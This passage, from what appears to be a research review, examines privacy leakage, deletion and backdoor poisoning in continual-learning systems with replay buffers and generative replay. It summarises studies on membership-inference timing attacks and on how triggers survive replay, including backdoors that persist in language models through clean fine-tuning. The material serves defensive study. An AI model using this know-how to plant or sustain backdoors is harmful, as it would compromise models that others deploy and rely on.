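The privacy risk also depends on which samples are stored. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) finds that outliers, samples far from the centre of their class, are particularly vulnerable even when the model does not overfit. iCaRL selects images that represent the class average, so it may happen to avoid the most exposed records. But Kozal and colleagues found that a large buffer prevents forgetting better if it includes images that the classifier was slow to learn, their rough measure of memorisation. If those images are also outliers, storing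 them to reduce forgetting may increase the privacy risk.

A continual learner can also reveal more to attackers because its owner may release a new version after every task, which lets them compare versions. *Updates-Leak* (Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) used changes in a model's outputs to infer and reconstruct the data behind an update. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Machine Learning Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2023) showed that access to several versions strengthens membership inference.

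*Timing is Everything* (Fu, Hong and Deng, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. Fu, Hong and Deng tried to work out when a record entered and left a model's training data. They updated image classifiers 60 times, adding and removing some records each time. Their attack tracks the model's confidence on one record across all the versions. It first learns to recognise the patterns from imitation models that the attacker has trained and updated, because the attacker knows when each record was added to or removed from those models' training data.

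The attack's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 71% and 80% for image classifiers. For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, it was 79%, compared with 70% for an attack that examines each version separately. The simpler attack's F1 score is this high partly because it usually labels most records as members. The difference in precision is larger, at 77% compared with 60%.

Fu and colleagues updated their models by fine-tuning and unlearning, without replay, so their scores cannot show which kind of replay leaks more. But they found that records were easier to detect the longer they stayed in the training data. A buffer keeps some records in training for many tasks, which suggests that those records are at higher risk. Restricting access to old versions of the model made detection less accurate. For a small language model, the F1 score fell from 90% with every version to 73%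 with half of them and 48% with a quarter.

A buffer may also hinder an attacker in some settings. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concerns agents that learn by trial and error. These agents store collected data in a replay buffer before training on it, which adds noise from the attacker's point of view.

### What a generator reveals

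Membership inference is less direct for a generator, because a generator gives no confidence score for a label. *LOGAN* (2017) noted this difficulty while testing such attacks. In *GAN-Leaks*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2019) looked for the generator output that most closely matched a given record. A very close match suggests that the record was in the training data. The attack works better for someone who can search using the generator's weights than for someone who has only generated samples. It also works better on generators with small training sets, which is a concern for continual learning because each task may bring only a little data.

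*Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models* (Hilprecht, 2019) describes two further attacks. One considers only generated samples that lie close to the record, and it works on any type of generator. The other, which reached high accuracy, targets variational autoencoders, the type that van de Ven and colleagues used for replay. Hilprecht also suggests that a regulator could legitimately use such attacks to test whether a company had trained a generator on a particular dataset.

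Artificial data isn't necessarily anonymous. In *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020) ran privacy attacks on artificial tables generated from personal records. The artificial data either failed to protect some people or lost much of its usefulness, and it was hard to predict who would remain exposed. People with unusual records were at particular risk.

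In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered about 100 training images from Stable Diffusion. They prompted it with the captions of 350,000 heavily duplicated training images and looked for nearly identical images that it generated repeatedly. From smaller diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, they recovered 1,280 images, or about 2.5% of the dataset, compared with the 1% that a stolen 500-image buffer would expose. But the attack required generating a very large number of images, and the models had trained on all their data at once, so the comparison shows only that a generator is not always safer than a small buffer.

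The risk of memorisation depends on the amount of data and the length of training. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire et al., 2025) shows that the training time before a diffusion model starts to memorise grows in proportion to the number of training images, while the time it needs to produce good images stays about the same. A model trained on a small task therefore has less time between producing good images and starting to memorise.

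Repeated copying from one version of the generator to the next may protect privacy, because rare details, including those that identify a person, may disappear along the way, as the details of the T-shirts did in Masip and colleagues' experiments. The newest task has no such protection, because the generator has just trained on its real images. An attacker with an old copy of the generator would also get less degraded images from the earlier tasks. Techniques that preserve image quality, such as generative distillation and trajectory replay, may preserve memorised images too. The attack studies above did not measure any of these effects directly, because none of them attacked a generator trained through replay.

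Training a generator with a buffer can expose past data in both ways. *Exploring Continual Learning of Diffusion Models* (2023) replayed stored images to a diffusion model. The model overfit at low noise levels, where it has to restore fine detail, but not at high ones. Its loss at low noise levels fell on the stored images but rose on other images from the same task. Giving the replayed images less weight in the loss fixed the overfitting.

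A frozen generator, like the one in DREAM, has not trained on the system's own data, so it cannot reveal that data. The stored text descriptions may still identify people, and the generator could reveal images from its original training set.

Language models that write their own replay text are both classifier and generator, so one attack applies to both roles. Fu and colleagues' timing attack achieved F1 scores of 84% to 95% on two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The attack measured how well each version of a model predicted a given text. These models also trained without replay.

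### Differential privacy

Attacks can show that a model leaks data but cannot prove that it doesn't. Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee by limiting how much any one record can affect the result of training. A training method $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

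A small $\varepsilon$ means the trained model would probably have turned out much the same without the record. The number $\delta$ allows an exception to this limit and is usually tiny, such as 0.00001.

The definition directly limits membership inference. Suppose that a record is equally likely to be in the training data or not, and ignore $\delta$. No attack can then be right more often than $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ of the time:

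| $\varepsilon$ | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Highest possible attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

Real attacks usually do much worse than these limits. Still, a guarantee with $\varepsilon = 8$ rules out very little by itself.

The usual method for training with differential privacy computes the gradient for each sample separately, scales down any that exceed a fixed size, and adds random noise to their sum. No single sample can then change the weights much, and the noise hides most of its remaining effect. In a GAN, only the discriminator receives real images, so only the discriminator needs to be trained this way.

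Generative replay has an advantage because a private generator's output can be used in any way, including to train later generators and classifiers, without weakening the privacy guarantee for old records. With exact replay, each update that uses a stored record uses up more of its privacy budget, the total leakage that the guarantee allows, and the buffer itself remains unprotected. Tobaben, Alrawajfeh and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Leakage via Output Label Space and Differentially Private Continual Learning*, list three earlier methods that train the classifier privately but keep an ordinary buffer. They warn that keeping such data for long periods can lead to leaks or conflict with the GDPR's limits on data collection and storage.

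Farquhar and Gal tested private generative replay on class-incremental Split MNIST. They trained a separate private GAN for each class and then deleted the real images. When they treated 1% of the data as public and used it without protection, the method worked better than replaying the public images alone, at both $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 2$. Without public data, it did significantly worse than the non-private version, even at $\varepsilon = 5$, a setting they call excessively generous. Their privacy guarantee covers only the generators. The classifier also trains on each new task's real images, so it would need its own private training to be released with the same guarantee.

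Pretraining on public images makes private generators much better. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (Ghalebikesabi et al., 2023) privately adapted a diffusion model trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 10$. This lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance to 9.8, from 26.2 for the best earlier private result. Classifiers trained on the generated images reached 88.0% accuracy, up from 51.0%. The experiment had only one task, so it could not measure how much forgetting such a generator would prevent.

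Tobaben and colleagues did measure forgetting, though with methods that adapt a pretrained classifier and use no replay. Their test divides 200 classes of drawings, sculptures and other depictions of objects into ten tasks:

| | No privacy | $\varepsilon = 8$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 74% | 65% | 33% |
| Forgetting, in percentage points | 6 | 9 | 12 |

Moving from no privacy to $\varepsilon = 1$ lowered accuracy by 41 points but raised forgetting by only 6, so most of the loss came from failing to learn the tasks well in the first place. Both methods did better than an improved version of an earlier private method that uses a buffer, so a good pretrained model can make up for the lack of stored data.

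Even when a classifier's weights are trained privately, its list of classes can leak information about the data. In an example from Tobaben and colleagues, a medical classifier at first distinguishes "Healthy" from "Type 1". If one new patient's record adds "Type 2", anyone who compares the old and new lists learns that such a patient was in the data. A conditional generator would leak in the same way. One remedy is to use a public list of diagnoses from the start. Another is to add noise to the number of records in each class and include only classes whose noisy count is above a threshold. At $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-7}$, the second remedy drops a class with fewer than 13 records at least 99% of the time, so the classifier may never learn to recognize a rare disease.

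### Deleting one person's data

Deleting a record from a buffer is simple if the organisation can find it. The organisation must also delete the label and, for DER++, the stored outputs. Deletion does not change the weights of a classifier that has already trained on the record. It does stop the record from being replayed, so its traces in the weights may begin to fade, as they did in experiments by Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues.

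A generator does not hold a person's data as a separate record that can be deleted. The most reliable remedy is to retrain it on the original data without that person's record, but generative replay has already discarded the original data. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing weights, for example by training the model to do worse on the record. This also requires the record, so the person may have to supply it again to have its influence removed. Afterwards, the organisation must still deal with any saved copies of the old generator and with the classifiers that learned from its samples.

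| Memory | How to delete a record | Where traces may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer of originals | Delete the sample and everything stored with it | Classifier |
| One generator for all tasks | Retrain on original data, or use approximate unlearning | Generator, its saved copies and the classifier |
| One adapter per task | Retrain or discard that task's adapter | Later adapters trained on its images, and the classifier |
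| Text descriptions and a frozen generator | Delete the description | Classifier |

Discarding a whole adapter also leaves the system unable to replay anyone else's data from that task. Deleting one record from a buffer barely reduces accuracy unless that record was one of the few left in its class.

Deleting a record can itself reveal information. Fu and colleagues removed a record from a language model's training data at the 36th update and put it back at the 70th. The model's confidence on the record kept fluctuating while it was absent and stabilised soon after it returned. Earlier studies that they review compared a model before and after unlearning to infer which records its owner had removed. An organisation that publishes a new version right after each erasure request could therefore expose the person who made the request. Combining several deletions in one update would make individual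 requests harder to date, but it would also delay erasure, which Article 17 of the GDPR requires "without undue delay".

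## What happens to poison that enters the memory

A buffer replays a poisoned sample exactly as it arrived. A generator produces new samples, which may keep the attacker's trigger, the false label, both or neither. What the classifier learns depends on the combination:

| Replayed image shows the trigger | Label fits the rest of the image | Effect on the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | It keeps linking the trigger to the attacker's class, so the backdoor persists |
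| No | No | It learns wrong labels for ordinary images, so it forgets the old class |
| Yes | Yes | It mostly learns the right class, but may still link the trigger to that class |
| No | Yes | It learns the right class, and the backdoor can fade |

### Exact copies in a buffer

Suppose an attacker adds a white square to some pictures of dogs and labels them "cat". The classifier can learn to label dogs with the square as cats and all other dogs as dogs. Replaying exact copies trains the classifier on both patterns again, because the buffer also holds clean pictures of dogs. Accuracy on clean pictures stays normal, and replay during each new task reinforces the backdoor.

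Without a trigger, a false label contradicts the correct labels on similar pictures. If only a few labels are wrong, the correct ones outnumber them and the damage is small.

With reservoir sampling, the buffer has on average the same share of poison as the stream. If 1% of the stream is poisoned, a buffer with 500 places holds about 5 poisoned samples. The number varies by chance, but it is between 2 and 8 about nine times in ten, and the chance of having none is below 1%. With 5 poisoned samples in the buffer, the probability that a random batch of 64 contains at least one is

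$$1 - 0.99^{64} \approx 0.47$$

(It is about 50% if a batch cannot contain the same sample twice.)

One pass through a Split CIFAR-10 task takes 157 updates with 64 new images each. If every update also replays 64 old images, the classifier trains on each of the five poisoned images in the buffer about 20 times during the task, or about 100 times in total. The new task's own data contains another 100 poisoned images, so replay doubles the classifier's exposure to poison.

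An attacker who poisons only the first task has less effect, because clean samples from later tasks gradually replace the poisoned ones. If 1% of the first task's images are poisoned and none of the later ones, the buffer changes as follows:

| After task | Poisoned images in the buffer, on average | Chance that none remain | Batches of 64 with at least one, at the average share |
|---|---|---|---|
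| 1 | 5 | 0.6% | 47% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 8% | 27% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 19% | 19% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 28% | 15% |
| 5 | 1 | 37% | 12% |

A ring buffer does not dilute the poison in this way, because a poisoned sample of an old class stays in it for good.

A smaller buffer makes the outcome of poisoning less predictable, but the average share of poison in the buffer stays the same. If 1% of samples are poisoned, a buffer with 50 places holds half a poisoned sample on average, and the chance that it holds none is about 61%. If one does get in, it makes up 2% of the buffer. This arithmetic supports only part of the claim by Alfous and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems*, that a small buffer increases the influence of malicious samples.

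Alfous and Kuniyilh also argue that replay does more harm in contrastive learning, which trains a network to give related samples similar features and unrelated samples different ones. Each replay would pull triggered samples closer to the features of the attacker's class, which could embed the backdoor more deeply than a false label would. This is plausible, but the paper has no experiments of its own, only an argument and a classification of attacks. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) also state in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* that a contaminated memory may strengthen the link between trigger and label, but the defence they test does not use a buffer.

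### Experiments with replayed backdoors

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners*, did test buffers. They tried a static trigger on 11 continual learning methods, including experience replay, A-GEM, iCaRL and deep generative replay. In their main tests, they poisoned 5% of the data in either the first or the last of ten Permuted MNIST tasks. They measured accuracy on triggered images, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

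In the domain-incremental and class-incremental tests, this accuracy fell to nearly zero on the poisoned task for every method. The trigger also worked on images from other tasks, although only one task's data was poisoned. iCaRL's selection of representative images did not prevent the attack.

These results don't show how much the buffer contributed. Elastic weight consolidation, which keeps no old samples, was also vulnerable. When Zhong and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the first task's data, the method's average accuracy on triggered images after all ten tasks was 14.48%, about 80 points lower than without the attack. A backdoor on simple digits can therefore survive without replay. To isolate the buffer's effect, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with the poisoned samples removed from the buffer but not from the original training data.

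The attack was weaker on Split CIFAR-10 and Split CIFAR-100. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the classifiers forgot the backdoor along with much else they had learned, since all the methods they tried forget a lot on these benchmarks. If so, methods that forget less would also preserve backdoors better.

Longer task sequences give attackers more opportunities. If each of ten tasks independently has a 30% chance of containing poison, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%. In one test, an attack that poisoned 1% of the data in three of the ten tasks was at least comparable to one that poisoned 5% in a single task.

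*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) tests the buffer more directly, with a backdoor in the experience-replay buffer of a detector for attacks on computer networks. The attacker therefore needed access to stored data. Overall accuracy held up, and the effect appeared only in the attack success rate. This fits the expected behaviour of exact copies.

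### Static triggers in generated images

A generator can also preserve a trigger. Zhong and colleagues poisoned the first task of Split MNIST, which contains only 0s and 1s, and looked at the images that a variational autoencoder replayed during the third task. The trigger appeared on 0s and 1s and also on 2s and 3s, although the second task's data was clean.

A static trigger is easy for the generator to learn because the same pixels change in the same way every time, regardless of the digit. Unlike a buffer, the generator can also add the trigger to digits that never had it in the training data, because one generator produces all the digits.

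In Shin and colleagues' method, the saved classifier labels the generated images, which may then spread the backdoor further. A backdoored classifier will assign a generated 2 with the trigger to the attacker's class, and the next classifier then learns a false label for a digit that the attacker never touched. This step is an inference from the procedure, because Zhong and colleagues showed the images but not their labels. But it fits their finding that accuracy on triggered images from all later tasks fell to nearly zero after they poisoned the first task under deep generative replay.

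Newer generators reproduce static triggers too, but the backdoor does not always survive with them. Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, trained diffusion models on poisoned images, though not in continual learning. In one test, they poisoned 10% of ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, by adding a pattern to pictures of other objects and labelling them "garbage truck". They then asked the model for garbage trucks:

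| Generated image | Share |
|---|---|
| Trigger, but not a garbage truck | 54% |
| Trigger on a garbage truck | 19.4% |
| Garbage truck without a trigger | 26.1% |
| Neither a trigger nor a garbage truck | 0.5% |

About 73% of the generated images had the trigger. If the ten classes were of equal size, only about half of the training images labelled "garbage truck" had it, so the model reproduced the trigger at a higher rate than it appeared in those training images.

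With only 1% poison, most of the generated images with a trigger did show garbage trucks. Their labels were therefore correct again, even though the trigger was still there. Pan and colleagues trained new classifiers on generated images and compared them with classifiers trained on the original poisoned data. The table gives the attack success rates for two added patterns and for a trigger that slightly warps the image:

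| Dataset and trigger | 1% poison, original data | 1% poison, generated data | 5% poison, original data | 5% poison, generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, pattern 1 | 87.1% | 0.7% | 99.4% | 55.6% |
| ImageNette, pattern 2 | 64.6% | 1.4% | 96.3% | 10.4% |
| ImageNette, warping | 95.7% | 1.7% | 99.8% | 3.4% |
| Caltech15, pattern 1 | 95.5% | 1.3% | 99.8% | 9.6% |
| Caltech15, pattern 2 | 83.0% | 47.7% | 95.9% | 64.8% |
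| Caltech15, warping | 90.0% | 29.6% | 99.8% | 52.4% |

At these poison rates, the generated data weakened every backdoor, but by very different amounts. Pattern 2 nearly disappeared on ImageNette but remained a serious threat on Caltech15, a smaller set with 15 object classes. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.5 to 12.5 percentage points, and part of that drop probably comes from training on generated images, whether or not they are poisoned.

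### How a lost trigger can cause forgetting

An attacker can also exploit what the generator loses. In *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023) used a separate network to compute a different trigger for each image. Their attacker can change the current task's training data but cannot see or change the victim's models or generated images.

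The attack uses a backdoor as a means of causing forgetting. The attacker never has to show the trigger at test time and succeeds if the classifier does badly on clean images from past tasks. Kang and colleagues explain the process as follows:

1. The classifier trains on the poisoned data for the current task. False labels appear only on images with triggers, so it still classifies clean images correctly.
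2. The generator trains on the same data but does not reproduce the triggers well.
3. During later tasks, it produces images with false labels and no triggers.
4. The classifier learns these false labels for ordinary images and forgets the old task.

The victim kept a separate conditional GAN for each task and labeled each generated image with the class requested from the GAN. In the main tests, 25% of the training images had a trigger and a false label. Another 15% had a trigger computed for a different image but kept their correct labels, so the attack altered 40% of the images.

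On Split MNIST, the classifier scored nearly 100% on each current task, but its accuracy on past tasks fell to about 25%. Clean generative replay kept accuracy high on all tasks, while training without replay brought it down to 0% on past ones. Less poison did less damage:

| Trigger and false label | Another image's trigger and correct label | Accuracy on past tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | About 25% |
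| 15% | 10% | About 30% |
| 5% | 5% | Above 70% |

On Split CIFAR-10, accuracy on past tasks fell to 0%, eliminating the benefit of replay. The attack did not lower accuracy on the current task. Kang and colleagues also trained a classifier on clothing pictures and then on digits. Its final accuracy on clothing was 66% with clean replay, 17% with poisoned replay and 14% without replay. The attack also worked when a variational autoencoder replaced the GAN, leaving 27% accuracy on clothing.

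Oddly, at 5% poison, the attack did more harm when the attacker knew less about the victim. The attacker trains an imitation of the victim's classifier to design the triggers. Accuracy on past tasks stayed above 70% when the two had the same architecture, but fell from 90% with clean replay to 35% when their architectures differed.

Kang and colleagues present this as evidence that the attack works without knowledge of the victim's architecture, but they don't explain why it worked better. One of the classifiers may have been more vulnerable, or the difference may be due to chance, since GAN training can vary considerably between runs. Swapping the architectures of victim and imitation and repeating each test several times would help distinguish these explanations.

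### Which triggers the generator loses

Kang and colleagues tested the loss of triggers in two ways on Split MNIST. They first trained detectors, which were 97% accurate, to count how many generated images had a trigger. A static white square appeared in almost the same share of generated images as of training images. Input-dependent triggers were much less common in the generated images than in the training images. Even when 90% of the training images had one, only 40% of the generated images did.

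After poisoning 25% of the generator's training data, they then trained a new classifier on generated images. Static triggers had an attack success rate of 100%, and input-dependent triggers had a rate of zero. This is the stronger evidence because the success rate directly measures whether a classifier can learn the backdoor from what remains of the trigger, even if the trigger is so faint that a detector could miss it.

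Variety alone does not make a trigger hard to reproduce. Kang and colleagues also tested triggers made of squares, triangles and circles in random colours and positions, and a GAN reproduced them easily. A generator can draw a random shape without considering the rest of the image, whereas an input-dependent trigger has to match the particular image. Learning that relationship takes many more examples. This explanation is reasonable, but they leave the theory to future work.

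They did not test a buffer, but they argued that the attack would fail against a memory that works "purely by rote". The argument is strong because the classifier does well on clean images when it trains directly on the poisoned data, and a full copy of that data should have the same effect. The outcome is less certain with a small buffer, because it would replay a few of those images many times.

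### Whether false labels explain the collapse

If a quarter of the images have false labels, most should still have the correct label, and a classifier that learns the most common label for each kind of image would still be right. Something else must therefore have helped bring accuracy down to 25%.

Kang and colleagues provide data that can test this. After all five Split MNIST tasks, they had a separate classifier, trained on clean digits, identify the generated images. It disagreed with the label on 24% of them. The detailed results make it possible to work out how often images that looked like a given digit also had that digit as their label:

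| Image looks like | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with the matching label | 95% | 89% | 74% | 83% | 74% | 78% | 76% | 79% | 68% | 64% |

Most examples of each digit have the matching label. The labels are most accurate for 0s and 1s, which belong to the first task, yet the classifier forgot these digits too. False labels in the final replay data therefore cannot explain the collapse by themselves.

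The trigger test supports the same conclusion. The new classifier trained only on generated images misclassified almost none of the images with input-dependent triggers. If it had learned mostly false labels, it should have made many mistakes. The generated images apparently contained enough correct information for it to learn the digits, at least when it did not have to learn a new task at the same time.

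Damage to the images is a likely cause. The attack altered 40% of the training images, and Kang and colleagues observed that the generator often turned triggers into random noise. Some images labelled 1 also showed other digits. The classifier may learn to recognise old digits partly by their noise. Test images of 0s and 1s are clean, like most of the new task's real images, so the classifier could mistake them for new digits. This can happen even when the generated images are not poisoned.

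False labels in later tasks may add to the damage. About 65% of the mismatches pair an old label with an image that looks like a digit from a later task, 13% pair a newer label with an older digit, and the rest pair a label and a digit from the same task. Random distortion would probably not be so one-sided. The pattern suggests that the attacker also gave old labels to some images in later tasks, which caused later generators to add wrong images to the old classes.

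Another experiment by Kang and colleagues does not fit the majority argument. They changed 25% of the labels on Split MNIST without altering the images. From the second task on, accuracy on the current task fell below 20%, compared with 100% without the attack. A minority of false labels should do far less damage, so their training setup may be unusually sensitive to wrong labels once replay begins.

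Researchers could help separate these causes by correcting the labels on the generated images and training the classifier again. If accuracy on past tasks recovered, false labels would be the main problem, and if it stayed low, the damaged images would be.

In the standard form of generative replay, the saved classifier labels the generated images. That classifier still recognises clean digits, so it should correctly label a generated digit that has lost its trigger. The attack might then do much less harm than it did to Kang and colleagues' conditional generators. However, the classifier could still mislabel badly damaged images, and nobody in the studies discussed here has tested the attack against this kind of labelling.

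### Filtering the generated images

Kang and colleagues tried to repair the replayed data by using an outlier detector to remove generated images with unusual features before the classifier trained on them. They set the detector to remove about 15%, 25% or 35% of the images. On Split MNIST, filtering helped slightly, especially when it removed about 25%, the true poison rate, but accuracy on past tasks still fell below 50%. On Split CIFAR-10, accuracy on past tasks remained close to 0%.

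The same detector easily removed clean images with false labels, so the generated images must have differed from clean ones in more than their labels. This again suggests that the images themselves were damaged. Filtering can remove the worst examples, but it cannot repair the rest, and a noisy image is no longer an outlier if noise affects much of its class.

These tests cover one type of filter and heavy poisoning. They do not show how well filtering would work at a poison rate of 1% or 5%, where fewer images would be damaged.

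### Backdoors that persist in the classifier

In Guo and colleagues' main attack, the attacker controls the whole training process for one task instead of only its data. All other tasks train normally. The attacker ties the backdoor to the classifier units that matter most to the poisoned task, because later training changes them relatively little. In one test with A-GEM, these units changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen units.

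The attack used a static trigger in the first task. The table shows the attack success rate and the accuracy on clean images:

| Benchmark and classifier | Generative replay, attack success | Generative replay, clean accuracy | A-GEM, attack success | A-GEM, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, small network | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Permuted MNIST, small network | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
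| Split CIFAR-10, small network | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Split MNIST, ResNet18 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Permuted MNIST, ResNet18 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Split CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

The first attack's success rate ranged from 0.89 to 0.94 under generative replay and from 0.85 to 0.93 under A-GEM. These ranges are too similar to show that either kind of memory is safer. A second attack, which changes the code that computes the loss for every task, had slightly higher success rates: 0.93 to 0.96 under generative replay and 0.91 to 0.97 under A-GEM.

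The backdoor apparently did not depend on the generator's memory. On Permuted MNIST, generative replay preserved so little that clean accuracy was only 0.26 with the small network, yet the attack success rate was 0.91. A backdoor can survive in the classifier's weights even if the generator has lost the trigger. Under generative replay on Split CIFAR-10, triggers with random colours and positions had a success rate only two points lower than static ones.

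Low clean accuracy makes the success rates harder to interpret, because a failing classifier might often assign the attacker's class regardless of the image. If the classifier were given the task, random guessing would produce a success rate of about 0.5 on Split CIFAR-10. The reported rates are well above that, but measuring how often clean images receive the attacker's class would give a fairer baseline.

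Another test shows that a backdoor's survival depends on which units it is placed in. Guo and colleagues compared the attack on important units with the same attack on randomly chosen ones, using A-GEM and Split CIFAR-10. With random units, the attack began to fail during the second task, so the buffer alone did not preserve the backdoor. This result is weak evidence about plain experience replay, because A-GEM uses its stored samples only as a constraint, and a few poisoned ones have little effect on their average loss.

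Replay methods may even help to erase a backdoor from the weights if the memory doesn't contain it, because they protect performance on the remembered samples and leave the weights otherwise free to change. On Split MNIST, Guo and colleagues measured an average weight change between tasks of 9.52 with A-GEM, a replay method, and 3.93 with elastic weight consolidation.

### Why ordinary backdoors fade in some tests

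Guo and colleagues also tested three ordinary backdoors under generative replay, with ResNet18 on Split CIFAR-10. On an example picture of a dog, the clean-label attack failed at task 2, the static trigger at task 3 and the input-dependent trigger at task 4. This seems to contradict Kang and colleagues, whose static trigger still had a 100% success rate after generation.

Part of the contradiction comes from how the studies measured success. The average results show a less dramatic decline than the turning points do. With a regularisation method, the three ordinary attacks had average success rates of 73% to 75% over the five tasks. An attack that worked perfectly for two tasks and then failed completely would have averaged 40%, so many triggered images must have continued to fool the classifier. Guo and colleagues report a similar trend under generative replay. The ordinary backdoors therefore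 weakened but did not all disappear within a few tasks.

The experiments also differed in several other ways:

| | Kang and colleagues' static-trigger test | Guo and colleagues' comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Handwritten digits | Small colour photographs |
| Generator | GAN trained on one task's real images | Deep generative replay over five tasks |
| Label of a generated image | Class requested from the generator | Saved classifier's answer, in the standard method |
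| Test | New classifier, after one round of generation | Same classifier, through four more tasks |

The type of image is probably the most important difference. Zhong and colleagues also used deep generative replay, and a static trigger survived on digits but had a weaker effect on Split CIFAR-10. Repeated generation therefore does not always erase a static trigger, but a weak generator like the one Guo and colleagues used may lose it on photographs.

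Labelling is another possible explanation. Once the generator loses the trigger, the saved classifier will usually give the image its correct label. The new classifier is then trained on the old class but not on the backdoor, so the backdoor can fade while clean accuracy stays about the same. Guo and colleagues found that the ordinary attacks weakened while clean accuracy stayed close to that of a classifier without a backdoor. In Kang and colleagues' system, the label does not depend on the image, so the false label remains even when the trigger is lost.

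A better generator could make ordinary backdoors last longer on photographs. The diffusion models that Pan and colleagues tested reproduced static triggers clearly, so the fading in Guo and colleagues' experiment may be partly due to an old, weak generator. But a visible trigger would not be enough to preserve a backdoor's strength, since classifiers trained on the diffusion models' images often had much weaker backdoors.

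Backdoors are harder to sustain in class-incremental learning, where the classifier must separate old and new classes, but they can still persist. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* (ICML 2026) reports that earlier attacks weakened substantially in this setting. The most advanced of them assumes that the units important to a task remain stable, which does not hold there. The paper's own attack kept a high success rate by linking the trigger to early layers, which change less.

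*BadGCL* (2026), which studies models that learn from graphs of connected items, measures "backdoor forgetting", the fall in attack success over successive updates. Its sequences contain 20 to 35 tasks, compared with five or ten in most image studies. Reporting backdoor forgetting alongside ordinary forgetting would show whether a memory preserves useful knowledge better than it preserves a backdoor.

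A backdoor can also survive replay of clean data. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) examines language models that already have a backdoor when their developer releases them. Users then train them further on clean data, in some tests with data replay. Methods that reduce forgetting also made the backdoor more persistent, provided that the model remained good at the task the attacker had targeted. Replaying clean examples of that task preserves the weights it needs, and the backdoor may depend on the same weights. Removing every poisoned sample from a memory therefore does not guarantee that later training will erase the backdoor.

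## Attacks on old tasks through the data of new ones

An attacker can also damage an old task by poisoning only the data of later ones, after the classifier and the memory have learned the old task from clean data.

The experiments in *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) went against the paper's intuition that replayed samples, as a correct memory of an old task, should counter the false memory created by poison. The loss weights also make that protection seem likely. When the model trains on its fifth task, generative replay gives each task a fifth of the loss. If poison makes up 1% of the new task's data, it has 0.2% of the total weight, while the replayed samples of the first task have 20%, a hundred times as much.

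### Triggers that never appear in the reminders

*Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (2020) pointed out that an attacker can use backdoor samples in the data of any later task to affect one that the classifier has already learned. The attack in that paper used a visible trigger against elastic weight consolidation. Umer and Polikar extended it to generative replay, with a trigger too faint for people to see.

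Against a regularisation method, Umer and Polikar's attacker adds the trigger and a false label to images from the new task. Against replay, the attacker uses images from the old task instead and hides them in the new task's data, where they compete with clean replayed examples of the same classes. This change should get around the built-in defence that Umer and Polikar see in replay. They did not compare the two versions of the attack against replay, so the strength of that defence is unknown.

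The next table shows accuracy on the first task under standard generative replay with 1% poison. The figures come from the 2021 paper (every later task poisoned) and from *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (only the last of five tasks poisoned):

| Benchmark | Setting | No attack | Poison in every later task | Poison in the last task only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
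| Rotation MNIST | Domain-incremental | 96% | 12% | 11% |
| Split MNIST | Domain-incremental | 96% | 45% | 46% |
| Rotation MNIST | Class-incremental | 73% | 9% | 8% |
| Split MNIST | Class-incremental | 84% | 42% | 43% |
| Split SVHN | Domain-incremental | 63% | Not tested | 14% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | Domain-incremental | 81% | Not tested | 40% |

Accuracy with elastic weight consolidation fell from 88% to about 10% on Rotation MNIST in both papers, so replay gave no visible protection. On the digit benchmarks, accuracy on the other tasks barely changed.

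The accuracy figures under attack come from a test set in which all the first task's images have the trigger, except those of the class that the attacker chose as the false label. On Rotation MNIST, that leaves one digit in ten clean, so a perfect attack brings accuracy down to about 10%. On Split MNIST, the 0s are clean and the slightly more numerous 1s have the trigger, so a perfect attack leaves accuracy at about 46%. A result near that level therefore means that the attack succeeded almost every time, although Umer and Polikar compare it to random guessing. On Split CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99%.

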